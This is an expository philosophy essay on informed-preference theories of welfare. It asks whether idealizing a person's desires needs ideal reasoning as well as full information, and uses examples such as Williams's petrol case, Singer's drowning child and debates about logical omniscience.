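# Ideal reasoning and ideal information in accounts of a person's informed preferences

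## Informed preferences and what goes into them

An informed preference is what a person would want if their information, their reasoning, or both were improved in specified ways. Philosophers and economists use the idea chiefly in theories of welfare, which try to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and in theories of reasons for action. Many writers in both fields start with what people actually want, but turn to informed preferences because actual wants often rest on mistakes.

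Accounts of informed preferences differ on how much better placed the person is imagined to be, and in which respects. Almost all correct false beliefs about the world. Some also remove faulty inferences, or have the person picture clearly what they know, or make the person's desires fit together. Whether these extra improvements belong matters a good deal, because many moral arguments supply no new facts and instead point out that a person's own views conflict. A friend, philosopher or AI assistant who makes such an argument may or may not be correcting the same kind of mistake as a false belief.

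### From actual to informed preferences

According to the simplest desire theory of welfare, as Heathwood describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, and not getting it is bad. Economists did much to spread this view. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consists of states of mind and used desires only to measure them, but their successors treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. The theory is a form of subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes make things good for them or give them reasons. Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that, for a subjectivist, the right sort of desire grounds the value of its object and is not just a reliable sign of a value already there.

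In this simple form the theory has counterexamples, and the easiest ones involve desires for means. People want an end for its own sake, and they want a means because they believe it will bring about an end. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel, so the fulfillment of her desire does her no good. Most desire theorists therefore count only desires for ends.

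That restriction does not help with a second case of Heathwood's, in which he longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, but getting it would be bad for him. Sobel adds the cases of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. People who lack information can therefore fail to want what would be good for them, as well as want what would be bad for them. The standard response is to ask what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts.

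Heathwood himself thinks a defender of actual desires can explain the pie without this move. Eating it is good in itself for him, since he badly wants it, but bad for him on the whole, because it will frustrate many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. Most writers have been less willing to rely on actual preferences, partly because ignorance is only one of their defects. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) lists others that critics cite: people's preferences shift with the wording of a choice, people adapt to bad circumstances and come to prefer them, and preferences sometimes fail to be transitive, meaning that someone prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Learning more facts about A, B and C may not fix this failure of transitivity.

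The best-known case in the theory of reasons comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams is torn about whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It would be very odd to say that he does. But if he drinks it, his desire and his false belief explain his action in just the way that reasons explain actions, and he acts rationally relative to that belief.

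Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink, and draws a general rule from the case. A desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if the person falsely believes that the action would help satisfy it. The petrol case fits either condition. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but drinking this will not satisfy it. If he learned the truth, he would put the glass down and still want a gin and tonic.

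A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because of some fact they have not learned. Williams holds that this fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing; otherwise one should say only that they would have a reason if they knew it. He also insists that all such corrections start from motives the person already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character who hates everything about military life but whose family presses him to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Williams argues that if no deliberation from Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist, it is very plausible that his family's claim that he has a reason to enlist is false.

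### What the improvements include

Idealization is the set of improvements a theorist imagines making to a person before asking what that person wants. Its two parts are ideal information, which removes false beliefs and supplies true ones, and ideal reasoning, which concerns how a person uses, compares and revises beliefs and desires, whichever facts they know. Subjectivists generally want both parts to consist of procedural requirements, which govern how attitudes arise or fit together but do not rule out any end because of its content. If the idealization deleted Owen's distaste for soldiering as unworthy, his own attitudes would no longer be deciding the matter.

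The petrol case calls only for ideal information. An older case, from Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), is harder to treat this way. A man drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He has no false belief to correct, but the bad effects, in Sidgwick's phrase, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt". He lacks vividness, which is how fully and concretely a person brings a known fact to mind. Sidgwick accordingly considered defining a person's good as what they would now want if they foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Critics of vividness suspect that the way a fact is presented can itself alter a desire.

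Later writers built on Sidgwick's idea. Rawls (1999), who credits him with it in *A Theory of Justice*, applies it to whole plans of life. He holds that a person's good is fixed by the plan they would choose after careful reflection in full knowledge of the facts. John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), separates the "manifest" preferences revealed by a person's behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if well informed and thinking well. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information at the right moment.

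James Griffin observed that a person who fully appreciated caviar might want it, while the same person with an untrained palate would get nothing from it. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), therefore treats the improved person as an adviser and asks what they would want their actual, unimproved self to want or pursue. Michael Smith, whose main book is *The Moral Problem* (1994), also uses an adviser, but requires the adviser's desires to form a unified and coherent set, according to Star's encyclopedia entry *Smith, Michael*. Coherence here means a fit among a person's attitudes, ranging from mere consistency to support by common principles.

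Set side by side, with operative words in quotation marks, the seven definitions look like this:

| Author | Facts | Freedom from logical error | Imagination | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | consequences "accurately foreseen" | no separate condition | "adequately realised in imagination" | none in this formula; a second one has desires "in harmony with reason" |
| Rawls | knowledge "accurate and complete" | "no errors of calculation or reasoning" | "what it would be like to carry out these plans" | "a coherent ordering" of plans |
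| Brandt | "relevant information" | criticism by "facts and logic" | an "ideally vivid way" of representing the information | no separate condition |
| Harsanyi | "all the relevant factual information" | "reasoned with the greatest possible care" | no separate condition | no separate condition |
| Railton | "aware"; in the fuller statement, fully informed | "rational"; in the fuller statement, free of cognitive error and of lapses in choosing means | in the fuller statement, vividly informed | no separate condition |
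| Williams | no dependence on "false belief" | "deliberative reasoning" | has "exercised his imagination enough" | no general demand, but deliberation covers how desires "can be combined" |
| Smith, as Star reports him | "fully informed" | "fully rational" | no separate condition | "maximally unified and coherent" desires |

Every row of the table has an entry under facts and in at least one other column, but entries in the same column can differ a good deal. Rawls wants the person to know every relevant circumstance, including the consequences of each plan, whereas Williams wants only to remove false beliefs and add facts close at hand.

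The accounts differ even more on reasoning than on information. Harsanyi is concerned with "careless logical analysis" of factual information, as when someone has all the figures but adds them up wrongly. He does not mention requiring a person's basic ends to agree with one another. He does exclude sadism, envy and malice because of their content, but only later, when adding up different people's preferences, so they can still be someone's true preferences. Williams includes more kinds of reasoning. For him, deliberation includes finding the most convenient or pleasant way to satisfy a desire, fitting several desires together by doing one thing before another, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and working out what would count as an entertaining evening. Little of this is logic in the strict sense, and much of it needs no new facts.

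The accounts differ most on coherence. Rawls requires that a person can rank any two plans, or judge them equal, and that the rankings be transitive. A person with monstrous or disconnected aims could pass that test. Smith's demand is far stronger, though he has since revised part of the theory around it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he judges his earlier book's account of how one can criticize a desire for an end to be wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Sidgwick's "harmony with reason" is a different requirement from either. He noticed that the formula about foresight and imagination can be stated entirely in terms of actual and hypothetical fact, with no "dictate" of reason in it. He called that formula intelligible and admissible, but thought it closer to common sense to treat the calm desire for one's own good as having authority over other desires.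 Rawls adopted the formula without that claim of authority.

### Why the facts got most of the attention

Philosophers commonly call these theories "full information" accounts, and the label has shaped the debate. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, one of the theories' main critics, describes them as concerned with what a person would want if she understood her situation "both intellectually and imaginatively", so information here includes imagination. Heathwood's general statement of the view likewise requires the person to know and vividly appreciate all the non-evaluative facts, but doesn't mention logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, in a list of rival idealizations, places Smith under full information or the absence of relevant false beliefs, though the coherence of desires sets his account apart from most of the others.

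Critics have mostly objected to how much the idealized person is supposed to know. Three of the objections Fumagalli quotes against the most demanding versions are that a fully informed counterpart would be too unlike the actual person to speak for them, that the actual person might not recognize the counterpart's authority, and that no single vantage point could be fully informed. Defenders also focus on knowledge in their replies. Sobel argues for idealizing because it gives the person a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like.

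Ideal reasoning has mostly gone in without argument. Rawls lists the competences he assumes, among them the coherent ranking of plans and the ability to stick to a plan against temptation, and then writes: "I shall not examine here these aspects of being rational." Fumagalli is more explicit than most, and separates information conditions from consistency conditions such as transitivity. He holds that a plausible theory needs some of each, since neither alone would make sure that people prefer what is better for them, and that both come in degrees. (He reserves "informed" for theories with moderate conditions and calls the demanding ones "ideal"; on the broad definition given at the start, both concern informed preferences.)

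Rawls does treat the two parts differently in one place. He allows that a person who does the best they can with limited knowledge has a "subjectively rational" plan, even if it turns out badly. Nobody should fault them for the gap between what seemed good and what was, provided it came from understandably mistaken beliefs or too little knowledge and not from "hasty and fallacious inferences". This is some evidence that too little information and bad reasoning are different kinds of failing, though it leaves open which kind an unnoticed conflict among one's own views would be.

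### Ana's watch

An example based on Peter Singer's 1972 article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* helps distinguish the two. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argued that one ought to wade in, even if it means getting one's clothes muddy. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference in itself, so people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to relieve famine abroad.

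Suppose that Ana would do more than muddy her clothes. She is wearing a watch worth $5,000, there is no time to take it off, and the water will ruin it. She thinks she ought to go in all the same. The price is not arbitrary. The charity evaluator GiveWell has in recent years put the cost of saving a life through the programmes it recommends at roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so the watch is worth about as much as it takes to save a child by donation. (The figure is an average over many gifts, and nobody can point to the child whom a particular gift saved. Ana does not think this matters.)

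Ana also has $5,000 in the bank. She intends to keep it, at first because she believes that the charity is useless and her money would save nobody. This belief is false, and it plays the same part in her thinking as the belief about gin does in Williams's case. A friend shows her the evidence and she accepts it. This factual correction replaces a false belief about the world with a true one.

If the false belief had been her only ground for keeping the money, the story would end here, with a donation. But Ana finds that she still thinks she may keep it. She now holds three views:

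1. She ought to save the drowning child nearby at the cost of a $5,000 watch.
2. Distance makes no moral difference, and the two cases are alike in every other respect that matters.
3. She may keep $5,000 with which a charity could save a distant child.

These views cannot all be true. If she ought to give up $5,000 for the child in the pond, and there is no difference that matters between that child and the distant one, then she ought to give up $5,000 for the distant one too, and the third view is false. Her views did not conflict before the factual correction, because she did not believe then that her $5,000 could save anyone abroad.

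Ana already knows what the charity does, what it costs and what will happen to the child without it, so she is missing no further fact about the world. When the friend then points out that her three views are inconsistent, that is a consistency correction. Any change Ana makes to remove the conflict is a repair. She could donate the money, decide that distance matters after all, or even give up her view about the pond.

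It is not obvious what the definitions in the table imply for Ana. An idealization limited to facts requires nothing more of her once she accepts the evidence about the charity. Smith plainly requires more, since he demands coherent desires. Rawls's and Harsanyi's definitions are harder to apply. Both exclude errors of reasoning, but Ana has failed to draw a conclusion that her own views support, which is different from miscalculating or drawing a fallacious conclusion. Two of those views are also moral, whereas the logic Harsanyi describes is the analysis of factual information.

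## Whether good reasoning is anything more than good information

Most of the theorists in the table require good reasoning as well as true beliefs. According to the reduction thesis, every failure of practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to want or do, consists in a missing or false belief. If the thesis is true, the requirement of good reasoning is redundant, because ideal information already guarantees ideal reasoning. A friend who corrects Ana's reasoning must then be supplying a belief that she lacked.

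In Ana's case, a defender of the thesis can easily point to the belief that her three views conflict. Whether such a belief counts as information depends on how one treats logic. People who seem to have every relevant belief and still go wrong are a harder test for the thesis.

### Hume's argument

Hume gave the classic defence of the thesis in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but a passion, Hume's word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing. When he is angry, he is no more making a claim about the world than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot conflict with the truth, and it can be called unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief, either that something exists or that some means will achieve the person's end. Even then,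 Hume adds, it is strictly speaking the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion. He accepts that, on this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger is not going against reason.

Hume also thought that desires change once the false beliefs behind them are corrected. He may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but when someone convinces him of his mistake, "my longing ceases". The reduction thesis needs this psychological claim as much as it needs the argument about truth, since ideal reasoning would have a role beyond correcting beliefs if desires failed to follow the corrected beliefs. Errors in arithmetic fit this account well enough. A merchant who makes a mistake when adding up an account ends up with a false belief about what sum will pay his debt. The careless reasoning that concerned Harsanyi is not a problem for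 the thesis either.

### The man who wants a Picasso

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, restates Hume's view as a strategy of trying to derive every rational criticism of a desire from a single norm for beliefs, that people should believe what is true and not what is false. The man with the petrol has a false belief. Smith adds a man who wants to buy a Picasso but doesn't realize that the painting in front of him is one. This man has a reason to buy the painting, and he fails to want to only because he lacks a true belief about it.

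Now suppose that he knows it is a Picasso, still wants to buy a Picasso, and has no desire to buy this painting. Smith calls this irrationality "of a fairly gross kind", yet there may be nothing wrong with the man's beliefs or how he forms new ones. Telling him more about the painting would not help. He violates a norm about desires, which is roughly that if a person wants to do one thing and believes they can do it by doing another, they ought to want to do the other. Smith says that the norm needs more careful wording. He gives the example of wanting money and believing that he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance. He is not irrational for having no desire to kill her, because other things he wants rule out that means. The Picasso case therefore works only if no competing desire, such as a dislike of the dealer, explains the man's indifference.

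On Hume's account, as Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, a person who is unmoved by the means to an end does not really desire the end, or desires something else more. Christine Korsgaard, whose 1986 article on practical reason Russell discusses, objects that one can easily imagine a being who correctly works out the means to its ends and is not moved by the result. Rage, grief or illness can put people in that state, which she calls "true irrationality". Even Donald Hubin, who works in Hume's tradition, grants in *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999) that its possibility "seems undeniable".

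Russell defends Hume on a different point, arguing that Korsgaard never explains how reason could move a person who has no relevant desire. Even if he is right, this does not save the reduction thesis, because the man in the gallery already has a desire that could move him. The thesis holds only if every apparent case of true irrationality is really due to a weak or competing desire. Someone can always insist that it is, but then nothing the man did or felt would count as evidence against the thesis.

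### What subjectivists have to worry about

A fault in reasoning that information cannot cure might not affect a person's informed preferences, and Sobel (2007), in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*, asks when it would. If people can use good information badly, subjectivists, who derive reasons from informed desires, must make sure that those desires did not arise from such misuse. Critics doubt that they can, because subjectivists rule out no end as too crazy and so cannot say that any deliberation ending in a life spent counting blades of grass must have gone wrong. And if information affects desires only by causing them to change, it is hard to see how a true fact could affect someone's desires in a way it ought not to.

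Sobel thinks subjectivists have paid too little attention to whether good reasoning requires more than good information. He reads even Railton's condition that the adviser be free of "cognitive error" as a condition on the adviser's information. Williams says more about reasoning, but Sobel suspects that many, and perhaps all, of Williams's examples can be explained by missing knowledge. Using one's imagination well, for instance, may just be knowing what the options would be like. This gives some support to the thesis that good reasoning reduces to good information, but Sobel still finds it very plausible that a person can know the facts and deliberate badly.

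He leaves out mistakes that come from lack of time or from sensible rules of thumb. Those mistakes matter when judging how well an actual person has deliberated, but the subjectivist is describing a perfect deliberator, who has unlimited time.

Subjectivists can respond to an alleged fault in three ways:

- Rejection: they deny that it is a fault.
- Indifference: they grant that it is a fault, but deny that it affects the desires on which their theory relies.
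- Accommodation: they grant that it would corrupt those desires, and add a condition that excludes it.

According to a view that goes back to Aristotle, a cowardly or ungenerous person deliberates badly. More facts might well leave such a person unchanged. The natural reply is to reject the view. Sobel's subjectivist answers that the person made no error of deliberation, and he thinks a critic would need an argument, not just the example, to show otherwise.

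### Weakness of will

Suppose Ana changes her mind and decides that she has most reason to give the $5,000 to the charity. She opens the charity's website but closes it without donating. This is weakness of will, in which someone knowingly chooses against their better judgment. Ana has no false belief about the charity or about what she is doing, and another fact about malaria nets would be irrelevant.

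Sobel recommends indifference here. A subjectivist bases a person's reasons on what they care about, not on what they choose, and the weakness affects only the choice. If the desires that determine Ana's reasons favour giving and she keeps the money, a subjectivist can say that she has acted against her reasons. The case would be a problem only for someone who thinks that choices define preferences, or that nobody can care about an end without being moved to pursue it. Sobel thinks a subjectivist need not hold either view.

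Gavin Lawrence, whom Sobel quotes, sees a more basic difficulty. A weak-willed person believes that she should not be pursuing the end she pursues, and Lawrence argues that a follower of Hume cannot accept that thought, because it treats ends as open to rational assessment. Sobel replies that a person who accepts subjectivism can believe that her deepest or best-informed concerns favour one option, wish that another would stop tempting her, and then give in, which seems to be all that weakness of will requires.

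The same reply covers the man who wants a Picasso, provided that the theory counts only desires for ends. He still wants the Picasso, and a theorist can work out the means for him. A theory that adopts all the idealized person's desires, including desires for means, needs a further condition like Railton's, which excludes lapses in choosing means. Weakness of will and failures about means are good evidence against the reduction thesis, but they give little reason to fear that a well-informed person would have the wrong ends.

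### Pencil sharpeners and grapes

Faults that occur while a person's ends are still forming are a more serious problem for subjectivists. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) borrows an example from Thomas Nagel. A man has been conditioned so that whenever he wants a drink and believes that the thing in front of him is a pencil sharpener, he wants to put a coin in it.

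Suppose a man wants to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he is thirsty, though he knows that pencil sharpeners don't dispense drinks. More facts would not correct this desire, because the fault is in how his belief and desire combine. A follower of Hume could reply that if he wants to insert the coin as a means to a drink, he must have a false belief after all, and if he wants to insert it for its own sake, he merely has an unusual end. Neither description fits very well, because the desire comes and goes with his thirst although he doesn't expect the coin to do anything about it.

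Korsgaard then changes the pencil sharpener to a soda machine. Putting in a coin is now the sensible thing to do, and the belief and the desire are connected in the right way. Yet if the man responds only because of his conditioning, she argues, he is no more rational than before, because he was simply conditioned to do something correct. So true beliefs and a sensible resulting desire are not enough to show that a person reasons well.

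In the last of these cases, the information itself causes the problem. Hubin observed that facts might make a person "go haywire", just as some old computer chips made wild calculations when they received certain inputs. In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) imagines that becoming fully informed about grapes might set off a chemical reaction in his brain that left him craving to count blades of grass on courthouse lawns as his main aim in life. He thinks this craving would be "an oddity of my brain, not an indicator of my true well-being".

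In this case, the man would have avoided the fault if he had remained ignorant. Learning where the craving came from might weaken it, but one can stipulate that it would not. If the craving is a mistake at all, the reduction thesis fails badly, because the man goes wrong by acquiring true beliefs.

The case led Arneson to give up subjectivism about well-being. Hubin concluded more narrowly that a person's reasons depend on what they actually want for its own sake, not on what they would want if informed. On this view, a man who has never studied grapes has no reason to count grass, though Hubin would accept that the man's reasons had changed if he did study them and the craving took hold. Sobel doubts that this solves the problem. What someone wants for its own sake probably depends partly on how they would respond in other circumstances, and a glitch could occur there too.

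### Strange processes and strange results

The grape case is disturbing both because counting grass is a strange thing to live for and because studying grapes is a strange way to acquire an aim. Sobel insists on keeping these concerns apart. A critic infers an output fault from the fact that the person ended up wanting something absurd. A process fault lies in how the desire arose and would be there whatever the person ended up wanting.

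Sobel argues that output faults give critics no independent argument. Anyone who infers a glitch from the man's craving to count grass has already assumed that reason forbids some ends, which subjectivists deny, and the story about brain chemistry adds nothing. If the fault was in the process, a passion for the cello that came from studying grapes would be just as suspect as the craving to count grass. And a woman who tried counting grass one afternoon, liked it and made it her life would show no process fault.

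For process faults Sobel recommends accommodation. Depression, for instance, can deaden a person's desires across the board, and information will often not revive them. A subjectivist could exclude its effects on the ground that it deadens desires whatever they are for, without passing judgment on any end. (Information does much more for a woman brought up to think herself unworthy of a vote. Her upbringing will usually have left her with false beliefs and little acquaintance with other ways to live, and correcting both may change what she wants. If she still has no interest in voting after giving the alternatives a fair trial, Sobel accepts that she may have lost a reason she would otherwise have had.)

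Sobel suggests handling the grapes case with a relevance condition. Perhaps desires count only if they come from appreciating the thing desired, and learning about grapes is no way to appreciate lawns. Like the requirement that preferences be transitive, this condition rules out no particular end. A procedural condition can still be implausible, and Sobel's example is a rule that only desires had on Tuesdays have authority. Brain scientists might also be able to identify glitches from the causal process alone, but if they did so by looking for peculiar desires, the original problem would return.

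Sobel admits that neither subjectivists nor their opponents have worked out what relevance is. Subjectivists can't use the obvious definition, that a fact is relevant to a desire if it counts for or against having it, because it presupposes the reasons they hope to explain. Williams's formula seems more promising. It says, roughly, that a fact is relevant if learning it would dispose the person to act because of something they already want. That excludes the grapes, since no earlier desire led to the craving, but it doesn't clearly exclude the pencil sharpener. The man's thirst does help to cause his desire to insert the coin, so the formula excludes his case only if "because of" means more than "caused by", and that additional meaning is what needed explaining.

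The gap also matters for Ana. Her friend's reminder about the drowning child seems relevant, since comparing cases is one of the most common ways to think a question through. But it tells her nothing about the charity or the money, so on a narrow reading it does not help her appreciate what she wants, which is to keep her $5,000, and is as irrelevant as the grapes. Explaining why it is relevant requires an account of good reasoning, which a longer list of facts will not supply.

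Sobel concludes only that critics have yet to identify a clear fault in the process of deliberation that subjectivists are worse placed than anyone else to recognize. He does not claim that subjectivists have an account of good deliberation. Kantians, who also want a procedural account of practical reason, still need to explain what good deliberation is too.

### Why a false belief spoils a desire

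Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, argues that a theorist cannot even idealize a person's information without assuming some standard for desires. Subjectivists in Hume's tradition say that no end is irrational because of its content, but they also reject desires that rest on false beliefs. Jian thinks that these commitments conflict.

A mistaken desire for a means is easy to fault, because a person who is wrong about the means wastes effort and misses the end. It is harder to say what is wrong with a mistaken desire for an end. Critics such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch say that correcting such a desire makes sense only if the facts give people reasons regardless of what they want. Sobel replied in his 2009 article that a misinformed person favours the thing as they imagine it, not as it is. Jian accepts this for likings. If someone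 wants an ice cream but is wrong about its flavour, the desire is a poor guide to what they will enjoy.

But many desires are not predictions of enjoyment. In the late sixteenth century, European explorers wanted to find El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America. They knew what finding it would be like and would presumably have been delighted. Their desire was genuine, but Jian considers it defective because the kingdom did not exist, so nothing they did could satisfy it. Under Jian's feasibility principle, it is a rational defect to have an end that is not even minimally feasible. A desire is supposed to lead the person to change the world to match it, and a desire for the impossible cannot do that, just as a false belief fails to match the world as a belief is supposed to.

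The exact content of the desire matters. If the man in Williams's example wants this very glass of gin, he wants something impossible, because the glass contains petrol. If he wants a glass of gin within reach, there may be one elsewhere on the table. If any gin will do, his desire never included the mistake about the glass.

One might object that a mathematician is not irrational to search for a proof she has no chance of finding. Jian replies that people hesitate to criticize her because she does not believe the search is hopeless, but that her project is still defective. Jian is willing to call the defect "normative" instead of rational if readers prefer. That concession weakens the argument here, because if infeasibility is not a failure of rationality, Jian has shown only that correcting people's desires presupposes some standard for desires, not that ideal information already includes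 a piece of ideal reasoning.

The principle also does not identify a new fault in reasoning that more information could not correct. Explorers who learned that El Dorado did not exist would normally give up the search, as Hume would expect. The principle explains why that fact should matter to them. But it does so by ruling out some ends because of their content, so it is not a procedural requirement in the sense that most subjectivists want. It also has no bearing on Ana's decision, since keeping $5,000 in the bank is feasible.

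### Whether someone who knew everything could deliberate

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that enough information makes good reasoning impossible. The target is theories like Smith's, on which what people have reason to do is whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of them would do or advise. To be omniscient is to know every event that will occur, and a person's own future actions are events. Baker's argument, in its final form, has three premises:

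1. If a person is certain that she will do something, and her certainty does not rest on her own deliberation, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational person must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient person is certain, on grounds other than her own deliberation, about everything she will do.

It follows that nobody could be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

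The phrase about grounds is there because people often know what they will do from having decided to do it, and such knowledge is harmless. But if a woman can predict from the state of her brain and the laws of neuroscience that she will sign a cheque tomorrow, it is hard to see what point there would be in wondering whether to sign.

Baker supports this intuition with a derivation. Let *p* be the claim that she signs. She is certain of *p* and certain that she will sign only by deciding to. She cannot revise either certainty at will, because both rest on conclusive evidence. A perfectly rational person never decides on something incompatible with what she is certain she will do, so she cannot decide not to sign. Only luck could now stop her from signing, and she does not control luck, so signing is inevitable as far as she is concerned, and she would have to reason like a fatalist. In Baker's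 notation, *p* → □₀*p*, where □₀ marks whatever holds in every future she has the power to bring about.

Perhaps she could ignore what she knows about her future while she deliberates, as Baker ignores students' taste in music when grading their papers. But a teacher ignores such knowledge because it is useless or might mislead. A theorist who defines the right answer as whatever a fully informed person would choose has no prior standard for judging any knowledge useless or misleading. Sobel lacked a full reply to the grape case because he had no account of relevance, and the same gap causes trouble here.

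Treating the idealized person as an adviser does not avoid the problem either. To advise on every possible situation, Smith's adviser must know what the person she advises would do on becoming ideal, which amounts to knowing what she herself would do.

Baker directs the argument at theories that explain all practical reasons and leaves open whether it works against narrower ones, such as Railton's account of a person's good. It doesn't seem to apply to Williams, who adds only facts close to what the person is doing. Baker also concedes that the argument might not apply to a theory like Brandt's, if the theory counts whatever desires would survive full information and gives deliberation no role. But information would then affect desires only as a cause, with nothing to mark its effects as improvements, and the man who studied grapes would again be a problem.

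The remaining option is to make the person slightly less than ideal. Baker thinks this may be the best way for such theories to develop, but sees several versions of it and no principled way to choose among them. The person could lose some knowledge, the ability to control her motives by deliberating, or some of her coherence. Losing knowledge looks like the mildest change, but it is not enough for her to be ignorant only of her future actions, because they follow from facts about her brain, her character and the laws of physics. She must either be ignorant of many of those facts too, or know them and fail to draw the conclusion they entail, which would be a failure of reasoning much like Ana's.

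## Whether the logical consequences of a person's views are new information

Baker's idealized person could know every fact about her brain and still not know her own future actions, if she never drew the conclusion those facts entail. One could say that she lacks a piece of information, the conclusion, or that she has all the information and fails to use it. Either description could also apply to Ana, who knows everything relevant about the charity but has not noticed that her three views conflict. Which description is right depends on what information is, and philosophers have two main accounts of that.

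### Two models of information

On the possible-worlds account, information rules out possibilities. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the content of a belief is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. A person knows whatever is true in every world that, for all they know, could be the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this definition of knowledge to the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

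Suppose Ben knows that his bank opens on Saturday or Sunday, or both. He also knows that it doesn't open on Saturday. The table gives every way of assigning truth (T) or falsity (F) to the three sentences involved.

| Row | "It opens on Saturday" | "It opens on Sunday" | "It opens on Saturday or Sunday" | Logically possible? | Fits what Ben knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | yes | no |
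| 2 | T | T | F | no | no |
| 3 | T | F | T | yes | no |
| 4 | T | F | F | no | no |
| 5 | F | T | T | yes | yes |
| 6 | F | T | F | no | no |
| 7 | F | F | T | no | yes |
| 8 | F | F | F | yes | no |

The possible-worlds account includes only rows 1, 3, 5 and 8. Only row 5 fits what Ben knows, and in that row the bank opens on Sunday. So on this account he already knows the conclusion, and a friend who spelled out the argument would not rule out any more rows. This holds for every valid argument, because the conclusion of a valid argument is true in every world where all its premises are true. Bjerring concludes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that, on this account, anyone who knows a claim also knows everything it entails, however long the proof, and everyone knows every truth of logic.

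A person who believes every logical consequence of what they believe is logically omniscient. A fully informed person, who has ruled out every world but the actual one, is logically omniscient, but on this account so is someone who knows almost nothing.

Inconsistent beliefs are even harder to represent. No possible world fits all three of Ana's views, so the set of worlds they allow is empty, as it is for anyone whose beliefs conflict. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, report Hartry Field's example of the problem. One person believes that he can trisect a 60-degree angle, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, so the two should have the same content, yet the first person will reach for a compass and the second for coloured pencils.

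Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives a finer-grained account, based on a suggestion of Ian Hacking's. A world is "personally possible" for someone if nothing they have experienced or worked out has ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. If Ben has not attended to how the third sentence combines the other two, he starts with all eight rows. What he knows then leaves rows 5 and 7, and in row 7 the bank is shut on Sunday. Once he notices that the third sentence is true just when at least one of the others is, he can rule out rows 2, 4, 6 and 7, and he learns that the bank opens on Sunday. (Hardly anyone would miss so short an inference, but with a long enough formula anyone might.)

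On this account, a consequence can be new information for Ben even though he has made no new observation of the bank. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, D'Agostino (2013) similarly describes deduction as informative but not empirical.

A theorist who grants the idealized person all the facts therefore has to say what counts as information. On the possible-worlds account, a person with any information at all is already logically omniscient. On a finer-grained account, having all the facts makes the person logically omniscient only if they include facts about what follows from what. Harsanyi and Brandt presumably did not mean to include such facts, since they mention information and logic separately.

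Logical mistakes do not seem to threaten the reduction thesis on either account. On the possible-worlds account nobody makes them, and on Pettigrew's account they can be a lack of information like any other. But neither account describes very well how people actually miss the logical consequences of their views.

### How people miss what follows from their beliefs

Robert Stalnaker, a leading defender of the possible-worlds account, has tried to reconcile it with apparent logical ignorance. Part of his explanation is that the person is ignorant about words. *Logical omniscience* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of a man walking around in a T-shirt who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. He is unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works, not how warm it is. Similarly, someone stuck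 on a theorem may not know that a certain sentence expresses a necessary truth. That is a contingent fact about the sentence, so learning it rules out possible worlds in the ordinary way.

Schwarz doesn't think this covers the hard cases, and uses chess to show why. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend explains that the opponent can now move a bishop to a certain square, that the player must reply in one of two ways, and that each reply allows checkmate. The player already knew each of these facts and had not misunderstood any words. Schwarz concludes that her problem was "one of access, not ignorance", because she had all the information she needed but had not put it together in a form she could act on.

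The other part of Stalnaker's explanation is about access. He and David Lewis suggested that a mind can be fragmented, with different bodies of information guiding a person in different situations. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this idea with the example of two people doing a crossword who need a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would immediately say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them fills in the blanks. Elga and Rayo say that both have the information, but only one can access it to solve the clue. They represent a fragmented mind with an "access table", which gives a separate, coherent set of degrees of belief for each type of situation.

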